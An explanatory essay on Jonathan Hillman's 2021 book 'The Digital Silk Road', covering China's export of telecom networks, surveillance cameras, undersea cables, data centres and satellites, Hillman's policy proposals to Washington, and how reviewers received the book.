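# Jonathan Hillman's "The Digital Silk Road" (2021): Its Argument and Reception

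## The book, its author and its account of how China caught up

In October 2021 Harper Business published *The Digital Silk Road*, a book by the American trade and infrastructure specialist Jonathan E. Hillman, with the subtitle *China's Quest to Wire the World and Win the Future*. The book covers the spread abroad of Chinese mobile networks, surveillance cameras, undersea cables, data centres and satellites. In the German edition, *Chinas digitale Seidenstrasse*, Hillman (2023) recalls how recent this is. Three decades earlier Huawei, now the best known of the Chinese suppliers, was a mid-sized reseller of other firms' equipment, and China's first link to the global internet, in 1994, ran over a satellite network belonging to the American carrier Sprint. Hillman argues that China has since turned from a buyer of networks into a supplier, and that this could bring it money, intelligence and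 the power to coerce. He does not regard Chinese dominance as settled, but he holds the United States partly responsible for how far China has come, and the first two chapters explain why.

### The Belt and Road Initiative and its digital side

The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of infrastructure projects and agreements abroad. Xi Jinping, the country's leader, announced it in 2013, and 140 states had joined by the time Hillman was writing. He had already published a sceptical book about it. In a set of slides on that book, also titled *The Emperor's New Road*, Hillman (2020) put China's promised investment at $1 trillion, compared with $140 billion for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. He also listed disappointments: a faltering "flagship" in Pakistan, unmet promises in the western Balkans and, under the heading "a management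 nightmare", a lack of criteria.

The Digital Silk Road is the technology side of the Initiative and is even more loosely defined. Chinese officials first mentioned it in 2015, as the "Information Silk Road". According to *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions*, it takes up only 56 of the 5,598 words in the English version of the founding document, and most of those are about cables and satellite networks. China has no formal list of Digital Silk Road projects and no criteria for joining. Hillman readily acknowledges this. In an interview with Chater (2021), *Jonathan Hillman on the Digital Silk Road's Increasing Importance*, he described it as "a set of activities" that nobody certifies. He thinks the name is partly a marketing device, which became useful once Chinese technology firms came under closer scrutiny abroad. The Digital Silk Road also supports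 "Made in China 2025", Xi's plan to win dominant market shares in high-tech industries.

Hillman had to decide for himself what belonged in the book, and Table.Media's *Book review* (2021) found the resulting picture vague. Much of what he describes began years before the term "Digital Silk Road" existed. His claims are best read as being about Chinese technology companies abroad and the state that backs them, whatever Beijing calls the effort.

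### Hillman and his research

Hillman came to the subject from research on physical infrastructure. From 2016 to 2022 he was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, where he directed the Reconnecting Asia Project. The project's staff compiled an open database of infrastructure that, according to CSIS's *Reconnecting Asia Project Database* (2020), held more than 14,000 projects across Eurasia by December 2020. It covered seven types: power plants, roads, railways, ports, freight-transfer facilities, transmission lines and pipelines.

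None of the seven is digital. Hillman told Chater that digital infrastructure had been there all along and that he "just wasn't paying enough attention to it". At Piraeus, the Greek port that a Chinese company controls, visitors notice the ships and containers, but Huawei has also rebuilt the port's data network. The database therefore gave Hillman long experience with Chinese projects but no count of digital ones, and he builds the book largely from individual cases.

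Hillman has spent the rest of his career in and around the US government. He directed the writing of reports and speeches for the US Trade Representative from 2014 to 2016, according to his Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) biography, *Jonathan E. Hillman*. After the book came out, he joined the State Department's policy planning staff (2022 to 2023), then advised the secretary of commerce (2023 to 2024). CSIS stopped updating Reconnecting Asia in June 2022, according to CSIS's *About*. Hillman is now CFR's senior fellow for geoeconomics, and much of the 2026 work CFR lists for him concerns the stakes Washington is buying in private companies.

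Hillman had planned to research *The Digital Silk Road* in person, and to board a ship and watch its crew lay an undersea cable. The pandemic prevented most of this. Instead, he toured a large internet hub in Los Angeles and a data centre in Cape Town online, took web courses from Hikvision, the Chinese firm that makes more surveillance cameras than any other, and signed up as a test user of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. He found interviews easier to arrange than before, but acknowledges that he could not wander around a site or ask his fellow students why they had enrolled.

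Desk research answers some questions better than others. Hikvision's course for camera installers is first-hand evidence of what the company teaches, and Hillman noticed that the instructors never even told students to check local regulations. But the course cannot show how a police force abroad uses the installed cameras.

### Seven chapters, four layers

CommBox's library record, *The Digital Silk Road*, lists the book's seven chapters. The first two, "The Network Wars" and "Ctrl + C", cover the history. The next four, "Wherever There Are People", "Five Hundred Billion Eyes", "A Crease in the Internet" and "The Commanding Heights", each cover one layer of digital infrastructure. The last, "Winning the Network Wars", contains Hillman's advice to Washington.

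The first layer is wireless networks, the masts, radios and switching equipment that connect mobile phones; 4G and 5G are successive generations of these networks. Connected devices are other objects that send data over a network, from household appliances to fitness bands. Hillman's main example is the surveillance camera, and *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his testimony to a congressional commission, discusses this layer under the heading "smart cities". He is most interested in the safe city system, which links cameras, sensors and analysis software to a police or city command centre.

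The internet backbone consists of the long-distance cables, data centres and exchange points that carry and store internet traffic. Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of international data. The satellite layer includes BeiDou, the navigation system China completed in 2020 as an alternative to the American GPS, and the communications satellites China sells to developing countries. It also includes low-earth-orbit broadband, which is internet service from large groups of satellites flying 500 to 2,000 kilometres up.

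Hillman concedes that these layers do not cover all of China's digital activity. He chose them because artificial intelligence and big-data applications run on top of them, and because hardware has a physical location, which puts almost every device and cable under some state's jurisdiction. He also expects China to gain from combining the layers, since a network grows more valuable as users join and customers who have built on one supplier's equipment find it expensive to switch.

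### The belief that connection brings freedom

Hillman's history opens in London in 1989, weeks after the Chinese authorities had crushed the protests in Beijing. Ronald Reagan, who had recently left office, said there that "the biggest of big brothers is increasingly helpless against communications technology". Hillman had already quoted the line in CSIS's *Fear Won't Stop China's Digital Silk Road* (2019), along with Bill Clinton's prediction in 2000 that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". Clinton was then arguing for China's admission to the World Trade Organization, and he got a laugh by comparing Beijing's efforts to control the internet to nailing jelly to a wall.

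Other writers also expected the internet to weaken state control. John Perry Barlow, a libertarian writer, told the world's governments in 1996 that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Nicholas Kristof of *The New York Times* wrote in 2005 that China's leaders were digging the Communist Party's grave by giving people broadband, and in 2008 he still thought bloggers were outrunning the censors.

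Hillman argues that so many people held on to the idea for so long because it flattered everyone and was profitable. People of quite different politics could agree on it, and American companies, which led the industry, could believe they were doing good wherever they did business. Gibson (2021), in *Ties that bind*, a review for New Zealand's *National Business Review*, quotes Hillman's verdict that few recent ideas have been "as powerful, persistent and wrong". Hillman thinks the mistake was to confuse a tool with the purpose it is used for.

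Chinese strategists thought about networks in terms of power. In 1988, a year before Reagan's speech, the information-warfare theorist Shen Weiguang was lecturing at China's National Defence University on how technically advanced countries use networks to extend their reach into others. The Party took the forecasts of its demise seriously and began asserting authority over online activity in 1994, a year before the public could buy internet service. Rules published in 2005 banned spreading rumours and undermining social stability, among other things, and Hillman believes officials left the wording vague on purpose. Officials also limited the country's connections to the outside world to a handful of points, where they can watch, filter or cut the traffic.

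Foreign firms supplied much of the equipment. About 300 foreign vendors, many of them American, attended Security China 2000, a trade fair that state security agencies held in Beijing. Hudson, who reviewed the book for the US National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, notes that Chinese officials were by then openly describing their "Golden Shield", a national system of surveillance and data collection.

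### Know-how for market access: Nortel and Huawei

Export controls kept Western companies from selling China advanced telecommunications equipment until 31 March 1994. When the controls lapsed, the companies rushed in, and Chinese negotiators played them off against one another. To win access to the market, each firm tried to offer more intellectual property and partnerships with Chinese companies than its rivals did, so China could obtain the technology without having to steal it. The state backed the Chinese partners generously, and they grew into competitors. Once they had matured, officials narrowed foreigners' access to the market.

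According to ChinaFile's *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*, which draws on Eva Dou's history *House of Huawei*, many Western managers thought it was careful, good business to trade away part of their technology as long as they kept the best of it at home. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, also saw that foreign companies would hold back their best technology, and he concluded that technology transfer would never make a company self-sufficient. Huawei bought other kinds of expertise too. Hudson cites the book's figure of well over $1.5 billion that Huawei spent on American consultants between 1997 and 2012, and Gibson mentions a four-year engagement with IBM that helped turn Huawei into a sophisticated global operation.

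Hillman's main example of a Western loser is Nortel, the Canadian equipment maker. According to Policarpo's (2022) account of chapter 2 in *"The Digital Silk Road" By Jonathan Hillman*, Nortel agreed in 1994 to set up a research centre in Beijing and a semiconductor plant in Shanghai, expecting a surge of sales in return. The Canadian government agreed to finance Chinese purchases of Nortel's equipment. The company prospered for a while. Pearson (2020) reports in *Did a Chinese Hack Kill Canada's Greatest Tech Company?* that at its height in 2000, Nortel employed 90,000 people and was worth about US$250 billion, more than a third of Canada's benchmark share index.

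Then the positions reversed. Nortel partnered with Huawei to sell Huawei's broadband products, and Huawei now wanted Nortel's access to North American customers. Nortel declared bankruptcy in 2009. Huawei tried to buy it but dropped the bid over American national security concerns, and Nortel's assets sold for $7 billion. Hillman writes that Huawei had circled its rival "first as a dove, then as a hawk, and finally as a vulture". Huawei also recruited some of Nortel's best engineers to work on the next generation of mobile networks. Gibson goes further than Hillman's introduction, stating that Huawei hired "most of Nortel's staff".

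All of that was legal, and Hillman finds it more shocking than the cheating, which he does not deny. The American firm Cisco sued Huawei in 2003 for allegedly infringing its patents and copying its code. An article that China Watch Canada (2017) reposted says the two settled privately the next year, which left the allegation untested. But intruders certainly broke into Nortel. In 2004 they took more than 1,400 documents by Hillman's count, including technical papers, product plans and sales proposals. Pearson reports that close to 800 were sent to China on one Saturday in April, which may be only part of the same haul. The files travelled through the fibre-optic network that Nortel had built in Shanghai.

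No one has proved who took the data from Nortel. Brian Shields, the Nortel security adviser who investigated, followed the trail towards Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, but Hillman acknowledges that Shields could not prove the link. Shields has said that he is certain the hackers were Chinese but does not know who they were, and that he does not think Huawei did it, at least directly. The hackers' nationality is also an inference. Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos, cited in Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012), warned that someone in another country could have hijacked the Chinese server that received the data. The Chinese government denied involvement.

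It is even harder to establish whether the theft, or China at all, brought Nortel down. Shields blames the espionage, and Hillman writes that the company's collapse coincided with Huawei's rise for a reason. But University of Ottawa researchers who spent three years on the question found the causes mostly inside the company. *Critical errors led to Nortel's demise* (Henderson, 2014) reports that they blamed an inflexible business model, an arrogant culture that left good technology unused, and a "black cloud" of customer dissatisfaction. Nortel's value had also peaked four years before the known transfer of files, although by some accounts the intruders were inside its systems from 2000. Hillman himself writes that indebted Western firms were already quitting the network hardware business. Nortel's story is good evidence that Huawei gained from easy access and a failing rival, but much weaker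 evidence that China caused the failure.

### The customers Western firms passed over

Western companies had built their broadband businesses around large, wealthy markets. The US government, wary of big public projects and industrial policy, assumed that the market would eventually connect everyone else. It did not, and Chinese firms moved into the places that Western companies were unwilling to serve.

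Iraq is the most awkward case for an American reader. The 2003 invasion wrecked the country's telephone system, and in 2007, while Western companies hesitated, Huawei won a $275 million wireless contract. It later did something similar in Afghanistan. Hudson repeats the Middle East scholar Jon Alterman's remark, cited by Hillman, that the Americans were fighting without winning while the Chinese were winning without fighting.

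The same gap existed inside the United States, where rural telephone companies in a dozen states bought Huawei equipment. Hillman visited one of the places it served, Glasgow, Montana, which is among the most isolated towns in the country. He expected people to be alarmed when they learned that Huawei equipment carried their calls. Many had not known, but they worried more about the size of their bills and about losing their connection altogether, in a place where a call for help may have to travel a long way.

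## Hillman's case that building networks gives China power

Huawei entered places like Glasgow by offering low prices. Hillman's larger claim is about what happens once the equipment is running and the customer depends on it.

### From a low price to a hold over the customer

Hillman argues that a Chinese company first wins a contract by undercutting its rivals, often with a loan or grant from the Chinese state. Network effects and lock-in then make it hard for the customer to leave. As the company's market share grows, it earns more, has more say over technical standards and handles more data. Eventually the Chinese government could use that position to spy on a country or cut off its communications.

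Network effects make a network more valuable to each user as more users join. Hillman borrows the idea from Theodore Vail, the president who built AT&T's telephone empire. Vail remarked in 1908 that a telephone is useless without a connection at the other end. A network of *n* telephones can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten telephones allow 45 connections and twenty allow 190.

Lock-in occurs when a buyer stays with a supplier because switching would cost too much. Hillman and his colleague Maesea McCalpin applied this idea to surveillance equipment in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 CSIS brief. They expected high replacement costs to keep some countries with Huawei while their economies grew, which would give the company market share, wider use of its standards and foreign data to improve its technology.

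Hillman's argument depends more on lock-in than on network effects. A subscriber on a network that Huawei built can call someone on a network that Ericsson built, because both companies follow common standards. Much of the benefit of each new subscriber therefore goes to telephone users in general, not just Huawei's customers. But replacing a country's masts and switches is expensive regardless of what its neighbours have bought.

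Hillman relies on history for the last step of his argument, from supplying networks to wielding power. AT&T helped the US government with nuclear weapons, a missile warning system and secret communications for the president's aircraft. Britain is the closer parallel, and in CSIS's *War and PEACE on China's Digital Silk Road* he describes how British companies laid telegraph cables for profit and the government later added routes that touched only British territory. When the First World War began, Britain used its expertise to cut Germany's cables while keeping its own working. This history is also a warning for Beijing, because nationalist movements used the British network to organise against the empire.

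Much of Hillman's case is a forecast. According to CSIS's page for the book, China "could reap a commercial and strategic windfall" if it comes to run more of the world's networks than any other country. Before Congress, Hillman listed warning signs that he believes have already appeared: covert data transfers from the African Union's headquarters, hidden hardware in Pakistani street cameras, a cable that brought Cameroon little but debt, and a Laotian satellite majority-owned by Beijing. He said China could go much further, learning of patents before companies file them and of mergers while executives are still considering them. In a crisis, he said, it could disable an adversary's communications, financial markets and military systems.

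Hillman has not always distinguished between the two. In CSIS's *Competing with China's Digital Silk Road* (2021), he wrote in the present tense that China "is accumulating intelligence and building coercive power" through the systems it installs. To support the claim about coercion, he wrote that China had already put pressure on partners through "other forms of connectivity", meaning non-digital ones. None of the four warning signs is a case of Beijing switching off a customer's network.

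### Wireless networks

By 2021 the world was starting to split between countries that used Chinese suppliers and countries that did not. Most NATO members had raised barriers to Huawei's role in their 5G networks, and Australia and Japan had imposed restrictions. In most developing countries, however, Chinese companies were often the established suppliers, having offered equipment for 20 to 30 percent less than their competitors. Hillman writes that Huawei "is believed to have supplied" roughly 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. Hudson repeats the figure without the hedge. Operators often build 5G on top of their existing networks, so a poorer country that wanted a different supplier might have to build a new network from scratch.

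Montana shows how much that can cost. According to Montana Free Press' *Rural Montana's China tech challenge* (2024), the state's two largest telephone cooperatives had spent millions on cheap Huawei equipment for areas where for-profit companies invested little or nothing. They had been installing it for years when the federal government turned against Huawei in 2019, and they took a multimillion-dollar loss. By 2024 the government was compensating them for replacing the equipment, but it was unclear whether the money would cover the full cost. The people Hillman met in Glasgow, who cared more about cost and coverage than about spying, had judged their situation quite well. Few African operators could expect any government to pay to replace their equipment.

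Hillman still considered the global market open. Forecasts at the time put only 15 percent of mobile users on 5G by 2025 and nearly 60 percent on 4G. A third of the world's population lived in countries where an average earner could not afford a plan with one gigabyte of data. American sanctions were also hurting Huawei. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in the first half of 2021, and that its chairman said the company's aim was to survive.

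The slow move to 5G implied by the 4G forecast would give Huawei's rivals time. But if lock-in is as strong as Hillman thinks, it would also leave Huawei as the incumbent when African operators upgrade.

### Surveillance cameras and safe cities

According to the book, the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua made nearly 40 percent of the world's surveillance cameras. Hikvision, the larger of the two, could make 260,000 cameras a day, or two for every three babies born, and sold them in more than 150 countries, according to an edited excerpt that appears in part in HotAir's *China's American surveillance state*. Its products have also supported China's crackdown on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the western region of Xinjiang.

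Hillman found that this record intrigued many foreign leaders more than it appalled them. Some wanted to watch their opponents. But mayors in developing countries also want jobs, less crime and better services, just as mayors in rich countries do, and they have less money to spend.

The CSIS data support Hillman's account. Researchers found 73 safe city agreements between Huawei and buyers in 52 countries. Seventy-one percent were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free", but 71 percent were also in middle-income countries. Hillman and McCalpin concluded that income seemed to predict a purchase about as well as a country's freedom rating did. The idea that China exports authoritarianism to willing autocrats therefore leaves much of the demand unexplained.

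The instructors on the Hikvision course that Hillman took taught installers to "see more, see better" and did not mention safeguards. Hillman told Chater that being willing to sell to anyone helps such companies in the short term but could provoke a backlash later.

There is less evidence that Chinese suppliers use these systems to spy. Business Efficiency Solutions, a small American contractor, alleged in a lawsuit that Huawei had forced it to build a back door into the safe city system in Lahore, Pakistan, which would have given Huawei access to sensitive information about Pakistanis and their officials. Huawei has repeatedly denied that its equipment is used for Chinese spying, and the case was still in court when RFE/RL reported on it in 2021.

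There is better evidence that the systems fail to do what Huawei promised. The company claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Kenya's police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. In Pakistan, crime rose by 11 percent nationwide after the first projects in 2015, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*. A national figure is weak evidence of what happened on the streets that have cameras, and reported crime can rise because the police record more of it. These figures discredit Huawei's advertising, but they do not show that the cameras had no effect.

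Hillman counts such disappointments among China's weaknesses. They do weaken China commercially, but they are less reassuring about security, because a camera network that fails to reduce crime can still collect data.

### Cables and data centres

China took about a decade to go from depending on foreign companies for undersea cables to controlling the world's fourth major supplier, Huawei Marine. It began as a joint venture between Huawei and Global Marine, the British successor to the firm that laid a transatlantic telegraph cable in 1866. Nikkei's *China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions* quotes an industry executive as saying that Huawei offered "almost free projects at the beginning" to get into the market. Huawei Marine later laid enough cable to circle the earth.

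Huawei then sold its majority stake under American pressure. Nikkei dates the sale to late 2019 and Hillman to 2020. Hengtong, a Chinese cable maker, bought the stake and renamed the business HMN Technologies. The sale removed Huawei from the industry but left China's position in it intact. That position was still modest, since the three largest suppliers, based in the United States, Europe and Japan, held nearly 90 percent of the market.

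Hillman's example of strategic ambition is the Pakistan East Africa Cable Express, or PEACE. It was planned to link Pakistan with Djibouti, with a branch to Europe, and to give internet traffic its shortest route between Asia and Africa. In a commentary for CSIS, Hillman notes that Freedom House rated every country on the cable's Asian and African route "partly free" or "not free". He also told Congress that the intercontinental cables Huawei Marine had laid avoid the territory of the United States and its allies, and that they could become more valuable in a war.

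The South Atlantic Inter Link, a cable from Cameroon to Brazil, carries little traffic and has left Cameroon with a large debt to China, according to NSI's *Disrupting China's Digital Silk Road* (2021), a summary of a talk Hillman gave to a US defence audience. The summary cites the cable as an example of how China gains access to other countries' data, but a nearly empty cable has little data to intercept, so it is a much better example of a bad investment.

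Data centres bring Chinese companies closer to information that governments want to protect. *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy*, a May 2021 brief from CSIS's Reconnecting Asia project, counts 70 deals in 41 countries between Huawei and foreign governments or state-owned companies. Some were for cloud infrastructure (remote computers that store data and run software for a customer), and others were for online government services, including national identity systems, tax and elections. In 60 percent of the deals, Huawei combined equipment with services, and it could often sell to governments for which it had already built fibre-optic or wireless networks. This is the clearest evidence for Hillman's view that China gains by combining the layers.

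Chinese state money also helped. Where the researchers could identify the financing, it was nearly always Chinese. In the Serbian city of Kragujevac, a $2 million Chinese grant paid for a data centre with Huawei equipment. Before the centre was finished, Serbia had agreed to take cloud infrastructure and an artificial intelligence platform from Huawei for its national data centre, with another $13 million from Beijing. Hillman told Chater that he would refuse a free data centre but could see why others find it hard to turn down. A government that later wanted to leave would have to pay to move its data, and Hillman warned Congress that it might also face economic pressure from China.

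But the brief also found security, operational or financial trouble in 16 percent of the deals. Old and well-known ransomware knocked Cabo Verde's government services offline for four days. Papua New Guinea's $53 million data centre had poor security throughout, according to a leaked assessment, and fell into disrepair because planners had not budgeted enough for maintenance. In his talk, Hillman said Australia believed that China had planted faulty software on the servers there to steal data. Negligence and sabotage can leave similar security flaws, and the poor maintenance suggests at least some negligence.

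Huawei held only 4 percent of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held more than half of the global cloud market, and reviewers consistently ranked their products higher.

### The asymmetric strategy and its cost

Hillman thinks the cables and data centres serve what he calls an asymmetric strategy. China wants its companies to carry, store and analyse more of the world's data while it keeps its own network closed to outsiders. The three big state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, are expanding into Asia, Africa and Latin America, but to reach China's network a foreign carrier has to hand its traffic to one of them at one of a few entry points. Beijing also encourages data localisation rules, which require companies to keep data in the country where they collect it. These rules create demand for small local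 data centres, and Huawei offers one the size of a shipping container.

China's tight control of its network at home hinders its expansion abroad. The world's best-connected cities all have open internet exchanges, where many networks pass traffic directly to each other. Party leaders will not allow these exchanges, and no mainland Chinese city ranks among them. Because so few foreign networks can connect inside China, Chinese carriers have to rely on foreign companies to take their data onward. Hillman cites a 2019 Oracle analysis that found roughly 80 percent of China's international traffic passed through US and European carriers.

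This is probably the most important weakness he identifies, because in 2019 China needed its rivals' networks to reach the rest of the world, the reverse of the dependence his argument predicts. Beijing could reduce the problem by letting more foreign networks in, but it would have to give up some control. Hillman recommended this opening in his commentary on PEACE, noting that Britain had let foreign companies land telegraph cables freely and that London had become a global hub as a result.

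### Satellites

China decided to build its own navigation system, BeiDou, after the Gulf War and the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis showed its leaders the danger of relying on GPS. BeiDou now guides Chinese missiles, fighter jets and warships, and manufacturers also put it in phones, cars and tractors. According to Hillman, it is more accurate than GPS in the Asia-Pacific but slightly less accurate worldwide. China has begun offering the military-grade service to partners, and Hillman suggests that this could make its arms sales more attractive.

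Hillman's best-known figure about BeiDou needs care because sources describe it differently. He told Congress that the system provides "more extensive coverage than GPS" in 165 capital cities. The German edition of his book refers to the world's 165 most important cities, and Hudson to "the world's capitals". The figure comes from Nikkei Asian Review's *In 165 Countries, China's BeiDou Eclipses American GPS* (2020), whose headline refers to countries rather than capitals. EurAsian Times' *Chinese Beidou Navigation System Has Surpassed American GPS In Over 165 Countries* quotes the original finding from the American receiver maker Trimble that BeiDou satellites observe the capitals of 165 out of 195 countries more frequently than GPS satellites do.

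The testimony is therefore right about the capitals, but the figure measures how often satellites are overhead. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position, and extra ones help mainly where buildings or hills block part of the sky. The figure does not show that BeiDou is more accurate in those cities or that more people use it. Using BeiDou also does not mean giving up GPS, since many phones combine the two.

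Communications satellites make countries depend on China more directly. A country could buy its own satellite, along with the launch, ground stations and training, for about $250 million, most of it lent by the Chinese state. At least nine countries had bought one or were doing so by early 2021.

Nigeria was an early customer. According to TechCabal's *A $11.4m debt puts Nigeria's space ambitions at risk* (2026), China's Export-Import Bank lent it $200 million towards a satellite that cost an estimated $311 million. The satellite was launched in 2007 and failed the following year, and a Chinese-built replacement followed in 2011. In 2018 a Nigerian minister announced plans for two more at $550 million. Advanced Television's *Nigeria orders 2 satellites from China* (2018) reports that the Chinese side had agreed to pay the whole cost, and that the manufacturer would take a stake in Nigeria's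 state satellite company. The supplier's power over Nigeria became clear in 2026, when, according to ADF Magazine, it threatened to deactivate the replacement's transponders over an $11.4 million debt that Nigeria denies owing.

Laos gave up more at the outset. Beijing owns most of the country's first satellite, so it can control it without a back door or an unpaid loan. Hillman's account of the satellite trade as a whole is less flattering to China, because several of the satellites had trouble at launch or in operation and many of the buyers struggled financially.

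China also trailed SpaceX, Amazon and the British-based OneWeb in low-earth-orbit broadband. Some Western satellites pass data to one another by laser instead of through a ground station, which makes the traffic harder for a government to monitor. Hillman expected China to copy what worked, cover the losses with state money, and offer a version that favoured state control. It might also use its loans to win landing rights (the permission a satellite company needs to serve a country) and to obstruct its competitors.

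Hillman saw an opening for the United States in poor and rural markets. Western companies had passed over them partly because ground networks were expensive to build, and satellites would remove much of that cost. Customers there would still need help paying for the service.

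## Hillman's advice to Washington and how reviewers judged the book

In his last chapter, "Winning the Network Wars", Hillman sets out a plan that includes helping poorer customers pay for satellite internet. He complains that Washington warned other governments about Huawei without offering most of them an alternative they could afford.

### Why warnings fail

Hillman had held this view since at least 2019. The American campaign against Huawei was then based on the risk of espionage. In a commentary for CSIS, he pointed out that even some of the richest democracies were reluctant to pay more for another supplier. Poorer countries would be even harder to persuade. The African Union had already shown that a spying scandal might matter little. In 2018 journalists reported that servers at its headquarters had sent confidential information to China every night for five years. But China had financed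 and built the headquarters, and in May 2019 the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei.

Hillman summed this up for Congress as "cost trumps security". His remedy is to compete for the customers. Gibson quotes him as wanting "a greater emphasis on commercial offence abroad" alongside security measures at home. Kirkus, the American book-review magazine, mentions his idea of a government venture capital fund to outdo Chinese financing. Public money matters to the plan because Western companies have long judged these markets not worth the risk.

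Hillman expects a less decisive result than the chapter's title implies. He told Chater that the contest would be "more endured and cost-minimized" than won. Success would involve a lot of technical drudgery and consist in large part of bad things not happening.

### CORE, Europe and India

Hillman wants the United States to lead a "Coalition of Open and Resilient Economies", or CORE. Hudson describes it as a flexible group of advanced and emerging economies that would take the lead in setting digital standards, protect its members' networks and support rising technology hubs "on the periphery".

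Hillman wants a coalition partly to match China's size. China has 1.4 billion people and a government that can direct money to its companies, even if it wastes some of it. But seven American allies (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) together spend more than China on research and development. Hillman also told Congress that without a coalition, Beijing could again play foreign companies off against one another to get their technology, as it did in Nortel's time.

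Europe would be an essential but difficult partner. It has no technology companies as large as the American giants, and some European leaders find those giants more threatening than Chinese firms. Hillman suggested that Washington could ease tensions with Europe through national privacy rules in line with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, more competition in the digital economy, and the international agreement on a minimum corporate tax. All three would require the United States to change its own policies. The call for more competition is also in some tension with his CSIS commentary, in which he urged policymakers to think about competition with China before "taking an axe to big tech". Google alone had spent $47 billion on data centres and undersea cables between 2016 and 2018.

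In return, Europe would bring its influence over rules. According to the website Politicon, Hillman wants to combine American commercial strength with the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because companies that must follow them in Europe often find it easier to follow them everywhere.

India, which Hillman calls the "critical swing state", would give the coalition a large developing market. But it relied heavily on Chinese hardware. In 2019 China supplied roughly two-fifths of India's telecommunications equipment and, together with Hong Kong, almost two-thirds of the equipment for India's data centres. India also shut down the internet more often than any other country and had stayed out of World Trade Organization talks on e-commerce. Hillman would therefore make India's participation depend on its actions and offer help with manufacturing and exports in exchange for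 reform.

The weakest point in CORE's design is that it needs India for its size, but India can hardly be called "open". If Washington enforced the conditions strictly, it could lose the partner it most needs in the developing world. If it waived them, the coalition's members would have little in common beyond wariness of China.

### Five proposals to Congress

Hillman gave Congress 15 recommendations in his 2021 testimony. One concerned the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the US agency that lends to and invests in projects in poorer countries. He wanted Congress to change the budget rules so that the DFC could make better use of its power to buy stakes in companies. He also wanted the DFC to appoint a senior official for digital investments and put more of its money into digital projects.

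Hillman also proposed to "put a price on security" by having American advisers help governments compare the full costs of rival bids, including maintenance, operation and the estimated cost of a security failure. A low opening price often leaves these out. Papua New Guinea's neglected data centre shows why a buyer might welcome the help even if it had no interest in America's rivalry with China.

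Hillman also proposed an international academy for Open RAN, a mobile network design that lets operators combine equipment from different suppliers. The academy would train foreign operators and share tested combinations of hardware. This is his most direct answer to lock-in, and it would help American companies, which are strong in the software and chips that Open RAN needs. He acknowledged that smaller operators might lack the skills to run it and that the technology could take up to a decade to mature. Many of the African operators he worries about are likely to choose their next network before then.

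Hillman wanted American diplomats to help satellite internet companies secure landing rights, and development banks to help low-income customers pay for the service. His fifth and last proposal was to publicise Chinese suppliers' false claims, covering poor performance and broken promises as well as security flaws. Kenya's crime figures are the kind of evidence he means. Such a campaign would cost little and appeal more to buyers' own interests than another warning about espionage would. But it would not provide an alternative supplier for a mayor who still wanted cameras.

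### Hudson's objections to the plan

Hudson admires the book but doubts that alliances will achieve much. He notes that, by Hillman's figures, the United States accounts for nearly 70 percent of the world's digital market value, China for 22 percent and Europe for less than 4 percent. Europe may therefore "lack the clout" to make an alliance decisive. He adds that multinational technology companies have power of their own, which can work against any alliance.

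However, market value is a poor measure of what Europe could contribute, because it mostly reflects the giant internet companies. Europe is home to Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's main rivals in mobile network equipment, where Hillman admits the United States lags. One of the three largest suppliers of undersea cables is also European. Hudson's remark about multinationals is the stronger objection, because a coalition of governments cannot order Ericsson or Amazon into a market that looks unprofitable.

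Hudson next objects that a true counterpart to the Digital Silk Road would take trillions of dollars, while the DFC and the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, could together commit no more than $195 billion. His estimate seems too high. Trillions might be the right scale for the whole Belt and Road Initiative, with its railways and ports, but digital projects are much cheaper. The $195 billion would pay for 780 communications satellites of the kind China sells, at $250 million each. But the cap covers everything the two agencies finance, so only part of the money could go to networks. A shortage of staff may matter as much. Hillman told Congress that in Africa, China had 10 to 40 government representatives for every American commercial officer.

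Hudson also wants a "net assessment", a systematic comparison of American and Chinese strengths and weaknesses. He argues that the United States often does not know what technology it has at the local, state and federal levels, and that it needs a complete account before it can properly meet China's challenge. Hillman had similarly recommended that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's long-range intelligence forecasts, study how the world's networks might develop over the next decade and publish an unclassified version.

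But Hillman's study would forecast trends abroad and their effect on American interests, whereas Hudson wants an inventory of American capacity at home. Hudson is right that this inventory is missing, but his case for doing it first is less convincing, since a government choosing a data centre this year will not wait for Washington to finish it.

### Praise, endorsements and honours

The book was generally well received by the press, to judge from what its publisher chose to quote.

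Profile Books, the book's British publisher, quotes Emma Duncan of *The Times* calling the prospect Hillman describes "terrifying". The *Financial Times* called the book "a gripping account of China's rise as a tech superpower". Jonathan Knee, in *Business Insider South Africa*, found it "engrossing" and admired its "on-the-ground journalism", although the pandemic had kept Hillman from visiting most of the places he wrote about.

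Excerpts like these can make a review seem more favourable than it is. Profile Books also quotes Tin Hinane El Kadi's judgement that the book is "assiduously researched and compellingly written", but the magazine that ran her review introduced it as a critique of "an alarmist account".

The jacket endorsements differ from reviews because publishers solicit them before publication. CSIS's page for the book reproduces four, from the political scientist Minxin Pei, the retired admiral James Stavridis, the former ambassador Jon Huntsman and Charlene Barshefsky, who was US trade representative when President Clinton predicted that liberty would spread by cable modem. Profile Books lists the book as a *Foreign Affairs* Best Book of 2022 and a *Guardian* Best Paperback of July 2022.

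### Reviewers who accepted the warning

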